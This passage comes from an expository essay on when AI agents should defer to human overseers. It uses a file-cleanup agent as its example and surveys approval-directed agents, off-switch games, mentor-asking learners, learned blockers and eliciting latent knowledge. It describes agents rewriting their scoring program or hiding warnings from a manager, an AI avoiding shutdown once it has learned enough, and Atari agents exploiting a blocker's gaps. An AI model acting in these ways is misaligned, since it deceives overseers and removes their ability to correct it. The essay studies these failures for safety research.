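Demski suggests having people classify invented cases set in worlds where nobody is labelling anything, so that the two meanings give different answers. He isn't sure exactly how this should work. It would also require the AI to describe its learned models in terms people can follow, which is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to report what it knows).

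### The manager's judgement now and later

An AI that depends on someone's estimate may also have a reason to change the estimate. Getting a high score by tampering with whatever produces the score is usually called "wireheading." Demski separates an easy wireheading problem, in which the agent tampers with its own scoring mechanism, from a hard one, in which the agent manipulates a person the score depends on.

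In March 2026, Steven Byrnes restated the distinction as four cases in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. The table applies them to the shared drive.

| Case | How the agent chooses | What it does on the drive |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | It maximises the score that its scoring program will give | It rewrites the program to report a high score |
| (b) | It scores plans with the program as it is now | It rejects the rewrite, which the present program scores badly |
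| (c) | It maximises the rating that the manager will give | It hides the missing-file warnings until the manager has rated the cleanup |
| (d) | It judges plans as the manager would judge them now | It rejects the concealment, which the manager would object to now |

In both pairs, the fix is to have the agent use the judge's evaluation while it plans. An agent of type (c) treats the manager's verdict as a future event it can influence. An agent of type (d), Christiano's approval-directed agent, uses the verdict while choosing, so a plan to corrupt the verdict must first pass the uncorrupted version.

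This matters for full deference because an AI that literally asks could belong to either type. If its goal is to get a yes, it will look for the wording most likely to produce one. An AI that judged its own question by the manager's present standards would not have that incentive.

Demski's distinction would not define "duplicate" for the agent, so an honest agent could still delete the copy that the second program needs. The distinction removes a reason to exploit the gap between estimate and fact, but the gap Wentworth found remains.

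Type (d) also has its own costs. Demski asks how anyone could come to trust the AI's learned model of human evaluation, and how such an agent could compete with agents that plan ahead. Byrnes explains that the model has to be learned because an AI considers far too many plans for people to inspect, and frames them in terms of a world model that people can't read. The learned model may judge plans differently from the real person. On competitiveness, Christiano concedes that the overseer's ignorance limits the agent. In Byrnes's example, an AI inventing nanotechnology might have to decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances" (a made-up phrase), and a model of a present-day human would have no basis for an answer.

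### Pride in being honest

Byrnes doubts that Christiano's own methods for building approval-directed agents will work well, but he wants to keep the idea and finds a working example of it in human psychology. In the example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. The trick would impress Hugh later, but while considering it, Alex imagines Hugh hearing about the plan and being appalled. So Alex drops the plan, or at least has a reason to.

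Byrnes attributes the pleasant feeling people get from thinking of themselves as honest to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. If he is right, imagined-Hugh has the same position in Alex's planning as the present overseer has in case (d). This would show that the arrangement is compatible with powerful general intelligence, which a diagram alone cannot show.

It is unclear how far the analogy supports the safety of such an agent. One commenter on Byrnes's essay asks what would correct the imagined judge if its approval drifted away from what is good. Byrnes's account strengthens this worry, because Alex is motivated by beliefs about Hugh, and the real Hugh may not care about honesty at all. An AI guided by an imagined data manager could likewise be sincere but mistaken about the real one.

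Another commenter suspects that Alex's restraint is really a way to preserve cooperation, since Hugh would turn hostile if he discovered the trick. Byrnes thinks there is more to it, because some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it.

The same discussion bears on competence. A person working on string theory can take pride in living up to Jesus or a cartoon character, though neither ever evaluated a string theory paper. Byrnes uses this to explain that the imagined judge approves of a kind of character and does not supervise the work. That approval may be enough to keep an AI honest, but the AI can't learn from it which copy a program reads. Byrnes says he has no overall plan, and he answers "I don't know!" to whether the analogy leads to safe AI.

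### Whether rough concepts are enough

Christiano replies to worries of this kind by arguing that an approval-directed agent rarely needs an exact concept. In a discussion on Arbital, he considers a user who says "paint all the cars pink". The AI would treat the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of, and would weigh the user's other concerns alongside getting the cars painted. Likewise, an agent told to "delete the duplicates" can treat the instruction as evidence about which deletions the manager would accept, rather than as a definition to execute. If it knows that people dislike broken programs, it can weigh that too.

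Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, objects that a model of human approval might generalise wrongly. As Christiano reports the objection on Arbital, the model might predict that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, with "utility" defined in a slightly inhuman way, and an AI acting on that prediction would kill its users. Christiano replies that this would be a comically bad prediction. For him, the open question is how hard it is for a machine to detect that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain.

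In the same thread, Ryan Carey says that the answer depends on how hard the AI searches. Near-misses are probably harmless if the AI picks from the sorts of things people ordinarily do. They may not be if it looks for the action with the highest predicted approval. Suppose the model wildly overrates one plan in 10,000, independently of the rest. An agent that picks a plan at random has a 0.01% chance of picking an overrated one. An agent that examines 10,000 plans and takes the top-rated one has a chance of

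$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

Christiano's reply holds for an agent that mostly proposes familiar actions and uses approval to screen out bad ones. It is much weaker for an agent that searches widely for whatever scores best. The concept is equally rough in both cases, so whether it is good enough also depends on how the agent uses it.

Christiano wants to treat the remaining disagreement as empirical and find out which concepts machines learn easily. He notes that hand-coding has a poor record compared with learning. On Arbital, Yudkowsky worries that the experiment may come too late. A simple system might appear to have learned a concept perfectly because the test problems resemble the training problems, and its misunderstanding might show only once the system is powerful enough for a mistake to be fatal.

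### Concepts the AI already has

One reader raises a different objection in the comments on Wentworth's essay, arguing that an advanced AI will know very well what people mean by their words, and even what wiser versions of those people would want the words to refer to. If so, a person can pick out the right variable in the AI's world model just by naming it in English.

Wentworth answers that an AI can understand what people mean without acting on it. Suppose designers train an AI to maximise how often someone presses a button, and that person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still supply a design with side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button. Even if the right concept exists somewhere in the AI, people still need a way to identify it and connect the AI's behaviour to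 it.

The reader then asks whether this is still a problem about pointers, and imagines an alien who fully agrees with a person, after much talking, on what "happiness" means but doesn't care whether humans are happy. The word refers to the right thing, but the alien lacks motivation, and the reader thinks that problem deserves a separate name. Wentworth replies that motivating the alien involves the same task again, because whether people use commands, rewards or surgery on its neurons, they must make sure they have picked out the thing they want and nothing else.

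This is partly a dispute about labels, but it matters in practice for full deference. A deferential AI is designed to act on what the overseer's words mean. If training has given it that disposition, and it has the overseer's concept, then plain English is enough to pick out the concept, and nobody has to locate the variable by hand. A more recent comment gives the example of language models, which interpret a request to pass the butter as meaning the butter on the table, not some butter farther away. Similarly, a good model may well interpret the manager's "duplicate" to mean copies nobody needs.

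Other commenters doubt that shared words guarantee shared concepts. An AI's idea of a fusion generator might cover only what makes fusion efficient, while a person's includes the safety features. Physicists kept using the word "gravity" even as new theories changed what they took it to be. An AI might also merely predict how a person will react to each word, rather than use the word to refer to the same thing the person does. Such an AI could get through a long conversation about duplicates without having the manager's concept. The objection therefore narrows the problem to concepts that don't carry over and AIs that use them only to predict reactions, but someone still has to identify those cases.

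How often concepts carry over depends partly on the world. Wentworth thinks "tree" does, because trees form a repeating pattern that any good predictor would find useful. *Elementary condensation*, an essay from July 2026, describes a mathematical theory by Eisenstat with a stronger conclusion, roughly that any two agents who organise the same data well enough will agree on its concepts. But the agent and the data manager have different data, since the agent has only byte comparisons and the data manager has conversations in the corridor. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says that Wentworth's own related work has too few worked examples and ties the mathematics to them too loosely. An August 2026 overview, *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes*, still lists the pointers problem as unsolved.

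### When the overseer's own model is wrong

An AI that understood the manager perfectly would know that the manager is mistaken about the analysis programs. It would then have to choose between the manager's yes and the no that a better-informed manager would have given.

A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* thinks the puzzle is easier if people's world models aren't treated as fixed. The manager has a rough outline of how things work and many hypotheses about the details, and expects to learn. Each hypothesis comes with a map $\iota$ from its detailed states $s$ to the states of the outline, and the reward is $r(\iota(s))$. In one hypothesis both programs read from one folder, and in another they read from two. "Needed" makes sense under both, so the manager's values still apply after the discovery about the folders. The AI can start from the manager's own assumptions and still do better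 than the manager, because it sees files the manager hasn't opened and can compute more.

Demski defends a similar view in terms of trust. Someone may believe that a distinguished psychiatrist judges depression better than they do, without sharing or even understanding the psychiatrist's theory of it. An AI could serve people's values using whichever models those people would regard as better at tracking what they care about. The data manager would surely trust a scan of the programs' settings over their own memory of the folders. If the agent asked which of the two to rely on, the manager could give a sound answer in a few seconds, and it would cover thousands of files.

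This is a good reply to the problem of inaccurate models but a weaker one to the problem of actions that don't fit. In the reviewer's scheme, the outline never changes, and everything the AI discovers has to map onto it. If the manager's outline has only two categories, files with a second copy and files without one, the hard-linked calibration file fits neither properly. Someone must decide whether it counts as one copy or two before the manager's values can apply to it.

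## The case for asking rarely and predicting the other answers

The data manager could decide in a minute whether a hard-linked calibration file counts as one copy or two. Reviewing each of the 40,000 files would take about 111 hours, and the agent could have guessed most of the answers. Under selective deference, it guesses those answers and asks only about files where the answer is likely to change what it does.

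### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better the expected result is if the agent learns the answer before it acts. Suppose deleting an unneeded file is worth +10 to the research group, deleting a needed one −100, and leaving a file alone 0. If $p$ is the probability that nobody needs the file, deleting it without asking is worth $10p - 100(1-p)$ on average. This is positive only when $p$ is above about 0.91, so below that the agent should leave the file alone. With a perfect answer, the agent would delete the file only if nobody needed it, which is worth $10p$ on average. The answer is therefore worth

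$$V(p) = 10p - \max\bigl(0,\; 10p - 100(1-p)\bigr).$$

| Probability that the file is unneeded | What the agent does without asking | Expected value without asking | Expected value with a perfect answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Leaves it | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.95 | Deletes it | 4.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 0.99 | Deletes it | 8.9 | 9.9 | 1 |

Each question also takes some of the manager's attention. If that attention is worth 2 on the same scale, the agent should ask about the first two files and delete the third without asking. It stops asking once it has enough evidence to be confident, so nobody has to write a rule for when to stop. It also has little reason to ask about files that someone almost certainly needs. At $p = 0.1$ it would leave the file alone anyway, so the answer is worth only 1.

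Deleting all 10,000 copies that the agent was 99% sure about is worth 89,000 in total, even with about 100 losses. Asking about every copy prevents those losses but lowers the total to 79,000, because the questions subtract 20,000. The group is therefore better off losing the files, provided that −100 is the right value for a loss. Both that figure and the conclusion are wrong if one of the files is the only record of an experiment that nobody can repeat.

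The agent also needs the right probability. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 to each file in a batch being unneeded when only 90% of them are, it will value each answer at 1 instead of 10. The answers also have to be accurate. Suppose the manager recognises every unneeded file but only half of the needed ones. At 0.95 the answer is then worth 2.5 instead of 5. At 0.80 it is worth nothing, because one in nine of the files the manager calls unneeded would still be needed. That risk is too high, so the agent would leave the file alone even after the manager said yes.

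### Why an uncertain agent would wait

The same calculation can give an AI a reason to accept being stopped. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI share one payoff, but only the person knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a very small one in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human, and only the human knows $U$. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

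A rational human lets the action through when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Compared with the better of the other two moves, waiting gains the robot

$$\Delta = \min\bigl\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\bigr\}.$$

$\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. For the file at 0.95, the two terms are 9.5 and 5, so $\Delta$ is 5, which matches the value of the answer in the table. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same reasoning underlies the standard theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The robot needs no separate instruction to obey, because the human stopping it is evidence that the action was bad by the standard the robot already uses.

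The theorem assumes that the human knows $U$ and acts on it, that the robot is working for the human's payoff but is unsure what it is, and that waiting doesn't reduce that payoff. A robot that is certain of $U$ will wait only for a perfectly rational human. In the paper's example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

For people who make mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, there is a more general formula. If the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

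$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the human lets the action go ahead, $\pi'$ is how steeply that chance rises as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's interruptions depend on how good the action is, and the second is what it would lose if they were random. The robot waits only if the first term is larger, which requires either a good deal of uncertainty or a person whose decisions track $U$ closely. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a human with limited rationality. The robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, so the paper warns against building AI on models that ignore uncertainty.

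Designers can't fix this by making the agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and that extra doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. An agent with artificial doubts about all 40,000 files would ask about every one, which would take the same 111 hours as full deference.

The condition that waiting carries no penalty matters just as much. If asking a question lowers the robot's utility by 2, the robot facing the 0.99 file will act without waiting. It should do so under selective deference, but in the off-switch game acting without waiting also represents disabling the switch. Real systems can separate the two, so an agent on the shared drive can skip a question about a file and still leave the manager able to halt it. The theorem gives no reason to expect an agent that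 has stopped valuing the manager's answers to leave the manager this ability, so designers have to ensure it some other way.

### When following orders costs the person

An agent that always does what people say will repeat their mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who gives orders and a robot that can either follow them or use past orders to infer what the person wants. They prove that the best possible robot always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it does better by sometimes disobeying, as a self-driving car should when a child accidentally switches it to manual. The more erratic the person is, the more the robot can gain in the long run by sometimes disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

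That proof assumes the robot has the right model of what people might care about. In simulations with ten possible actions, the researchers removed from the robot's model some of the features that mattered to the person. The robot then disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient, and it still did better than the blindly obedient robot. The robot looks for preferences that would make sense of an order, and if its model contains none, it treats the order as a mistake.

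On the shared drive, this could happen with the raw data that the funder requires the group to keep. Suppose the agent's model of a file covers only its size, its age and when someone last opened it. The manager tells the agent to keep eight-year-old data that nobody has touched, but approves deleting newer files that people use more. No weighting of size, age and use explains both decisions. The agent may conclude that the manager was careless and delete the data, when it could have learned the most from the manager's answer.

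Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot check its model by obeying its first ten orders regardless and recording how often its own method of inference would have led it to the same action. If it would often have acted differently, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In their simulations, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing from the model, and no worse when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err towards obedience.

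An agent can also have reason to bypass a person who makes no mistakes at all. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human can see everything the AI sees. In their main example, someone wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether it has legacy or modern deletion code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

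| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human's best policy is to refuse on 1.0 and approve on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code immediately and waits only when it has modern code, the average rises to 7/4, because it gets the +3 payoff and risks at worst a −1. So an assistant that shares the human's aims, working for a perfectly rational human, still does best by sometimes not asking.

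However, the assistant in this game can't tell the human which code it has. If it could, the human would approve only the two good combinations, and always asking would average 2, the best result of all. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But letting the human learn only a little more can make the AI defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, this happens when the human sees the full version number instead of only its first digit, although the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. It can also happen when the AI is allowed to send a few more messages.

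These results only partly support selective deference. The assistant acts alone because the human benefits, but part of the benefit comes from avoiding a poor question. "May I run this code?" leaves out the one fact the human needs. On the shared drive, the agent can't give the manager its comparisons of 40,000 files, but it could easily mention that two programs read the calibration file. It should try including that fact before concluding that the manager's answer isn't worth having.

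### When there is nothing left to learn

If an AI defers because it is uncertain, it may stop deferring once it is no longer uncertain. Yudkowsky's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents a version of this objection, using an AI that can't tell which of three utility functions is right but believes its programmers know. When they reach for the shutdown button, it should infer that it has been pursuing the wrong function and cooperate. But it could instead keep watching people until it knows which function is right, then pursue that function itself, more effectively than people can. Once it has learned all it can, it gains nothing by deferring. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down before it finishes learning.

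Making the AI's uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help. The AI defers because it thinks people's behaviour reflects the right function, in which case it can learn the function from that behaviour. If it can learn nothing from their behaviour, it has no reason to defer to them and will act on an average of the remaining possibilities. If one possible function valued paperclips and the other staples, the AI might prefer a universe filled half with each to anything people would plausibly do.

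Learning everything sounds harmless if an AI's hypotheses include the truth, because on the shared drive $p$ would approach 1 for files that nobody needs and 0 for the rest. But if every hypothesis the agent can entertain equates "needed" with "someone will open this again", more evidence will push the funder's files towards $p = 0.999$. An answer seems to be worth only 0.1 there, so the agent will never ask about them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) makes the point with a joke about an AI designed to follow human preferences, which announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

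Defenders of assistance games reply that this argument conflates two problems. If the AI's hypotheses include people's real values and it reasons accurately, then an AI that has learned everything and resists shutdown is correct that shutdown would be worse for people. The disaster requires bad starting assumptions or bad reasoning, which would damage almost any approach to alignment. Critics accept much of this but say it concedes their main point, which is that designers still have to specify a way of learning that ends up at the right values. Uncertainty was supposed to spare them from doing that. The critics seem right. An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, and this kind of deference can't correct a mistake in the starting assumptions.

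Another reply is that the limit may be a long way off. Until then, a somewhat uncertain AI will ask many questions worth asking, and it is unlikely to be unsure whether people want to be killed. Some also hope that the study of human judgement can advance quickly enough to keep the AI's assumptions adequate at each stage. Others doubt that a powerful agent should contain this uncertainty at all. Anyone with starting assumptions good enough to learn human values from evidence could do the learning first and inspect the result before letting any agent act on it.

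Yudkowsky's essay also says that a real solution might require the AI to believe that its own conclusions about value will be wrong even after it has accounted for that belief. The essay compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which an excellent predictor tells you that you will die in whichever city you choose. It doesn't offer a design for an AI with such a belief about its own conclusions.

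### Agents that ask a mentor less and less

Learning theorists have aimed for agents that gradually stop asking questions, and have tried to prove when this is safe. Most learning algorithms work by trying everything, which is unsafe when a wrong deletion can't be undone. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent doesn't know which is which and can't safely find out by experiment, but a mentor could tell it.

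*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised, pessimistic agent. The agent keeps a set of possible models of the world, weighted by how well they fit the evidence, and considers the most likely ones until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of the total weight. It then picks the plan whose worst result across those models is best. It hands the decision to a mentor when the mentor might do much better than this plan, or when every plan could end in zero reward.

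In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks falls to zero. The safety guarantee covers any event $E$ that has never happened before, as long as a program of limited complexity could recognise it. Nobody has to know in advance what $E$ is. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time on its own initiative is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

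where $w_E$ is the weight the agent gives at the outset to a model that matches the real world except that all reward stops once $E$ happens. The agent avoids $E$ because, as long as this model stays in its set, the worst case after $E$ is nothing at all. If $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is intractable except with very simple sets of models, and they give no bound on how long it takes to become self-sufficient.

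*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does give rates. It defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error, a crashed robotic vehicle or a disaster for society. The agent's payoff at each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps minus the agent's.

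They start with a negative result. In general, an agent whose share of questions falls to zero will, in the worst case, have a regret that approaches 1. It is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. To do better, the agent needs a mentor whose way of deciding is simple enough to learn, and what the paper calls local generalisation. This says that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk at most $L$ times the distance between them. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm but asks whenever the present situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. Its expected regret and expected number of questions are then at most of the order of

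$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T \qquad\text{and}\qquad T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T + D^n\right).$$

Here $n$ is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation, $D$ is the greatest distance between two situations the agent meets, $d$ measures how complicated the mentor's policy could be, and $\sigma$ is larger when the situations are more spread out. The first bound falls towards zero as $T$ grows. The second grows more slowly than $T$, so the agent asks about a shrinking share of its decisions.

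In the 2025 paper, the limit on questions grows more slowly with $T$, but the limit on regret also shrinks more slowly. The agent's total expected shortfall in safety is at most of the order of

$$L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T + \frac{1}{\sigma}\right),$$

and its expected number of questions is at most of the order of

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d + \frac{1}{\sigma} + \mathbb{E}[D^n]\right).$$

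It also shows that such an agent can do useful work as well as avoid disaster. In a world with unlimited situations, permanent consequences and no second attempts, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks less and less often. Plaut and colleagues believe they are the first to prove formally that this is possible.

Questions can become rarer very slowly. If we keep only the power of $T$ in the bound, an agent that describes each file with a single number would ask about roughly 3% of a million decisions. With ten numbers it would ask about roughly 53%, and getting down to 1% would take $10^{44}$ decisions. These are upper limits, so an actual agent might ask far less often, but they don't guarantee the data manager much relief.

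The assumption about similar situations is also hard to meet on a shared drive. The 2025 paper gives the example of X-rays with spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the two X-rays would have to place them far apart. Similarly, two pairs of identical files may have the same size, age and type, even though separate programs read the two copies in the first pair and no program reads either copy in the second. An agent that compares only size, age and type will apply the manager's answer about the second pair to the first.

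All three papers measure the agent against its mentor, so if the mentor destroys needed files, the agent will too. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use AI at all. The mathematics also assumes that the agent understands the answer perfectly. The mentor sees the same situation as the agent and replies with one action from the agent's list, so there are no words to interpret and no ambiguity like the two meanings of "duplicate".

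The mentor in these models also chooses the action, whereas the data manager only approves one. This matters because, as Cohen and Hutter explain, people may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions even if they would never have carried it out themselves. The manager would never delete a file from the calibration folders while a program was using it, but might well say yes to "May I delete the duplicates?"

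### Training a model to answer for the person

A learned stand-in is a model trained to give the answer the human overseer would have given. Christiano's essay *Concrete approval-directed agents* proposed an early scheme for building one into an agent. Each time the system acts, a learner proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system takes it. In the other 1% of cases, a second learner decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it does, the overseer scores both the proposal and the challenge, and the first learner has to propose again. Because the first learner is trained to choose whatever would score best under review, a small number of reviews should shape all of its behaviour. Out of 40,000 decisions, about 400 would reach the second learner, and the overseer would see only those it challenged.

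The operator can call on other agents of the same kind, and these always allow a challenge. Christiano hoped that AI systems would be nearly as good at explaining their actions as at choosing them, and that an operator with AI assistants could judge the explanations as if the operator were as clever as the assistants. He also hoped that the agent wouldn't learn to corrupt the judging, but he was least comfortable about this. He had already withdrawn one safeguard, a slightly less intelligent program that filtered what the operator saw, because the learners might find ways to communicate with it. He said this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come". The operator can learn from failed attacks on the judging process and repair it, but only if the failures aren't catastrophic.

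In a 2017 experiment with Atari games, a person watched a game-playing agent and blocked any move about to cause a "catastrophe", such as losing a life. The experimenters then trained a model, the Blocker, on the person's decisions and let it take over, because an agent can take 100 million frames to learn a simple game and a person would need more than a year to check every frame.

The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, but not in Road Runner. Agents there tend to discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where they can earn more points than on the second. The Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but at that rate 100 million frames would still include about 10,000 deaths. The agent found one method the Blocker missed, which was to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the coyote. The Blocker's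 training examples didn't include this method, and the agent found such methods more than 10 million frames after those examples ended. The agent explored at random and kept whatever scored well, so it was in effect searching for the Blocker's mistakes.

Both designs are now mostly of historical interest. The Blocker was a small image classifier whose only information about people came from its labels. Current agents run on large language models, which have learned a great deal about what people usually want before anyone labels an example, and developers train many of them to ask clarifying questions. In some coding agents, a classifier has replaced many of the permission prompts. Programs now also carry out the calculation from the shared drive. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Dong and colleagues in which an agent keeps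 a list of what the user might want, uses a learned model of the user to simulate replies to possible questions, and asks a question when its expected benefit outweighs its drawbacks.

Better models haven't solved the problem of knowing when to ask. Models ask less when they are acting than when they are judging a case. Kiyani and colleagues also find that models are poor at telling when help would improve their work. They tested three models, all well behind today's best, on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics. In all 12 combinations of model and task, a separate program that learned from experience when help was useful made fewer requests than the model did, and it missed no more of the cases where help would have mattered. When the program relied only on a model's stated confidence, the results were erratic, and it sometimes asked much more often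 than the model would have. Stated confidence is therefore a poor substitute for $p$ in the table. The experiment is weaker evidence about human overseers, since in the mathematics task, for example, the help came from a stronger AI.

### Cases that nobody checked

The main danger is that a stand-in will differ from the person in cases where nobody has compared them. An agent that skips questions when it is confident gets no corrections on the files it is most sure about, even when it is wrong about them.

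Kiyani and colleagues deal with this by having their program ask at random in a small fraction of the cases where its estimate of the value of help is below a threshold. It always asks above the threshold, and it adjusts the threshold based on what it learns. They prove that the share of useful help it misses will end up close to a target chosen in advance, whatever the data look like. But under this proof, with random checks in 5% of the cases below the threshold, the share could still be about 8 percentage points above the target even after 100,000 cases in which help would have mattered. In the experiments, though, the program settled near its targets.

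An average can still hide a small group of serious mistakes. Suppose 50 files on the drive are there only because of the funder's rule, and the agent is confident that nobody needs them. If it checks 1% of its confident decisions at random, there is a 60% chance it won't ask about any of the 50. If it checks 5%, the chance falls to about 8%, but in a long run of such files the agent would still delete 19 on average before the first check. The guarantee also counts every missed request equally, whether the result is an untidy folder or the loss of ten years of data.

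An agent that asks about unfamiliar cases, as the agents with mentors do, would not ask about these files either, because their size, age and use look just like those of the old data the manager has already told it to delete.

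## Whether people can understand what they are asked

If the agent does ask about the funder's files, it has to word the question so that it means the same thing to the manager as to the agent. How hard that is depends on how many concepts they share. Christiano describes the two extremes in his Arbital essay on approval-directed agents.

At the easy extreme, people share all their concepts with the AI, and it can assign a probability to any English sentence. Designers can then ask in English how the overseer would rate an action after a few hours' thought, and change the wording if they want a wiser overseer. At the hard extreme, the AI can assess only perfectly precise statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". People then share only the most primitive concepts with it, so someone would have to express "still needed" as a program. Christiano expects real systems to fall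 in between, with some shared concepts more reliable than others.

Christiano also considers an AI that learns only from examples. The overseer occasionally enters a score for an action, and the AI takes whichever action it predicts would get the highest score. If it is clever enough, it eventually learns that "approval" refers to whatever the overseer will enter. Christiano wouldn't use this design where the stakes are high. He is cautiously optimistic that examples alone can define approval, but he leaves open whether the AI must already share a vocabulary with its programmers.

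Large language models have brought practice much closer to the easy extreme, since an agent can now ask about duplicates in fluent English. But the agent may still form plans that English has no words for, or describe a plan in a way that doesn't match what it expects to happen.

### A plan with no translation

Byrnes invents a proposal to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". An overseer can only guess at an answer, because the proposal does not meet Wentworth's condition that the person's world model be able to represent the action.

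One commenter on *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* is more hopeful, noting that the AI did not start out with this concept. Either the concept is nonsense, like the torsion fields of pseudoscience, and the overseer should reject the plan, or the AI formed it from other concepts that are hopefully closer to ones people understand. Designers could therefore reward the AI for explanations that a simulated overseer understands well enough to rerun the experiments.

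This works for the hard links on the shared drive, because the agent can explain them to the manager in one sentence of familiar words. But explaining a concept in advanced physics might take a thousand sentences, each relying on the ones before.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a reason to think that training an AI to explain a discovery may take more computation than training it to make the discovery. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers a little at a time to improve its predictions, and nothing in that process resembles a person learning from arguments and experiments. A system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could plausibly take much more computation to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold. If so, a company that insisted on explanations would fall behind one that didn't, even if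 every concept could be explained in principle.

### The vault and the diamond

However, an overseer may not need to understand a plan if the AI will honestly report what the plan leads to. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the task of getting such answers "eliciting latent knowledge". The ARC report by Christiano and his co-authors explains it with the example of a vault that holds a diamond.

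An AI operates the vault's locks, traps and other machinery. It relies on a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The AI tries many sequences on the predictor and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Most sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them only by the predicted footage.

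One of these sequences might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake without any sign of it in the footage. But the predictor gets the footage right by modeling what would happen in the room, so its calculations presumably include the swap. Engineers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the same calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter honestly answers "no", people can reject the sequence without understanding how the thief made the swap.

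The reporter is hard to train because people can't label the cases where the footage misleads them. Engineers would therefore train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see exactly what happened, and hope that it still answers honestly in hard ones.

To show how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each use a Bayes net, a network in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that influence it. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". One reporter, which they call the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and picks the human value that matches its position. A rival reporter, the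 human simulator, uses only the footage and the actions, and answers with what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly carries it off | No | No | Yes |
| A thief leaves a fake that looks real on camera | No | Yes | No |

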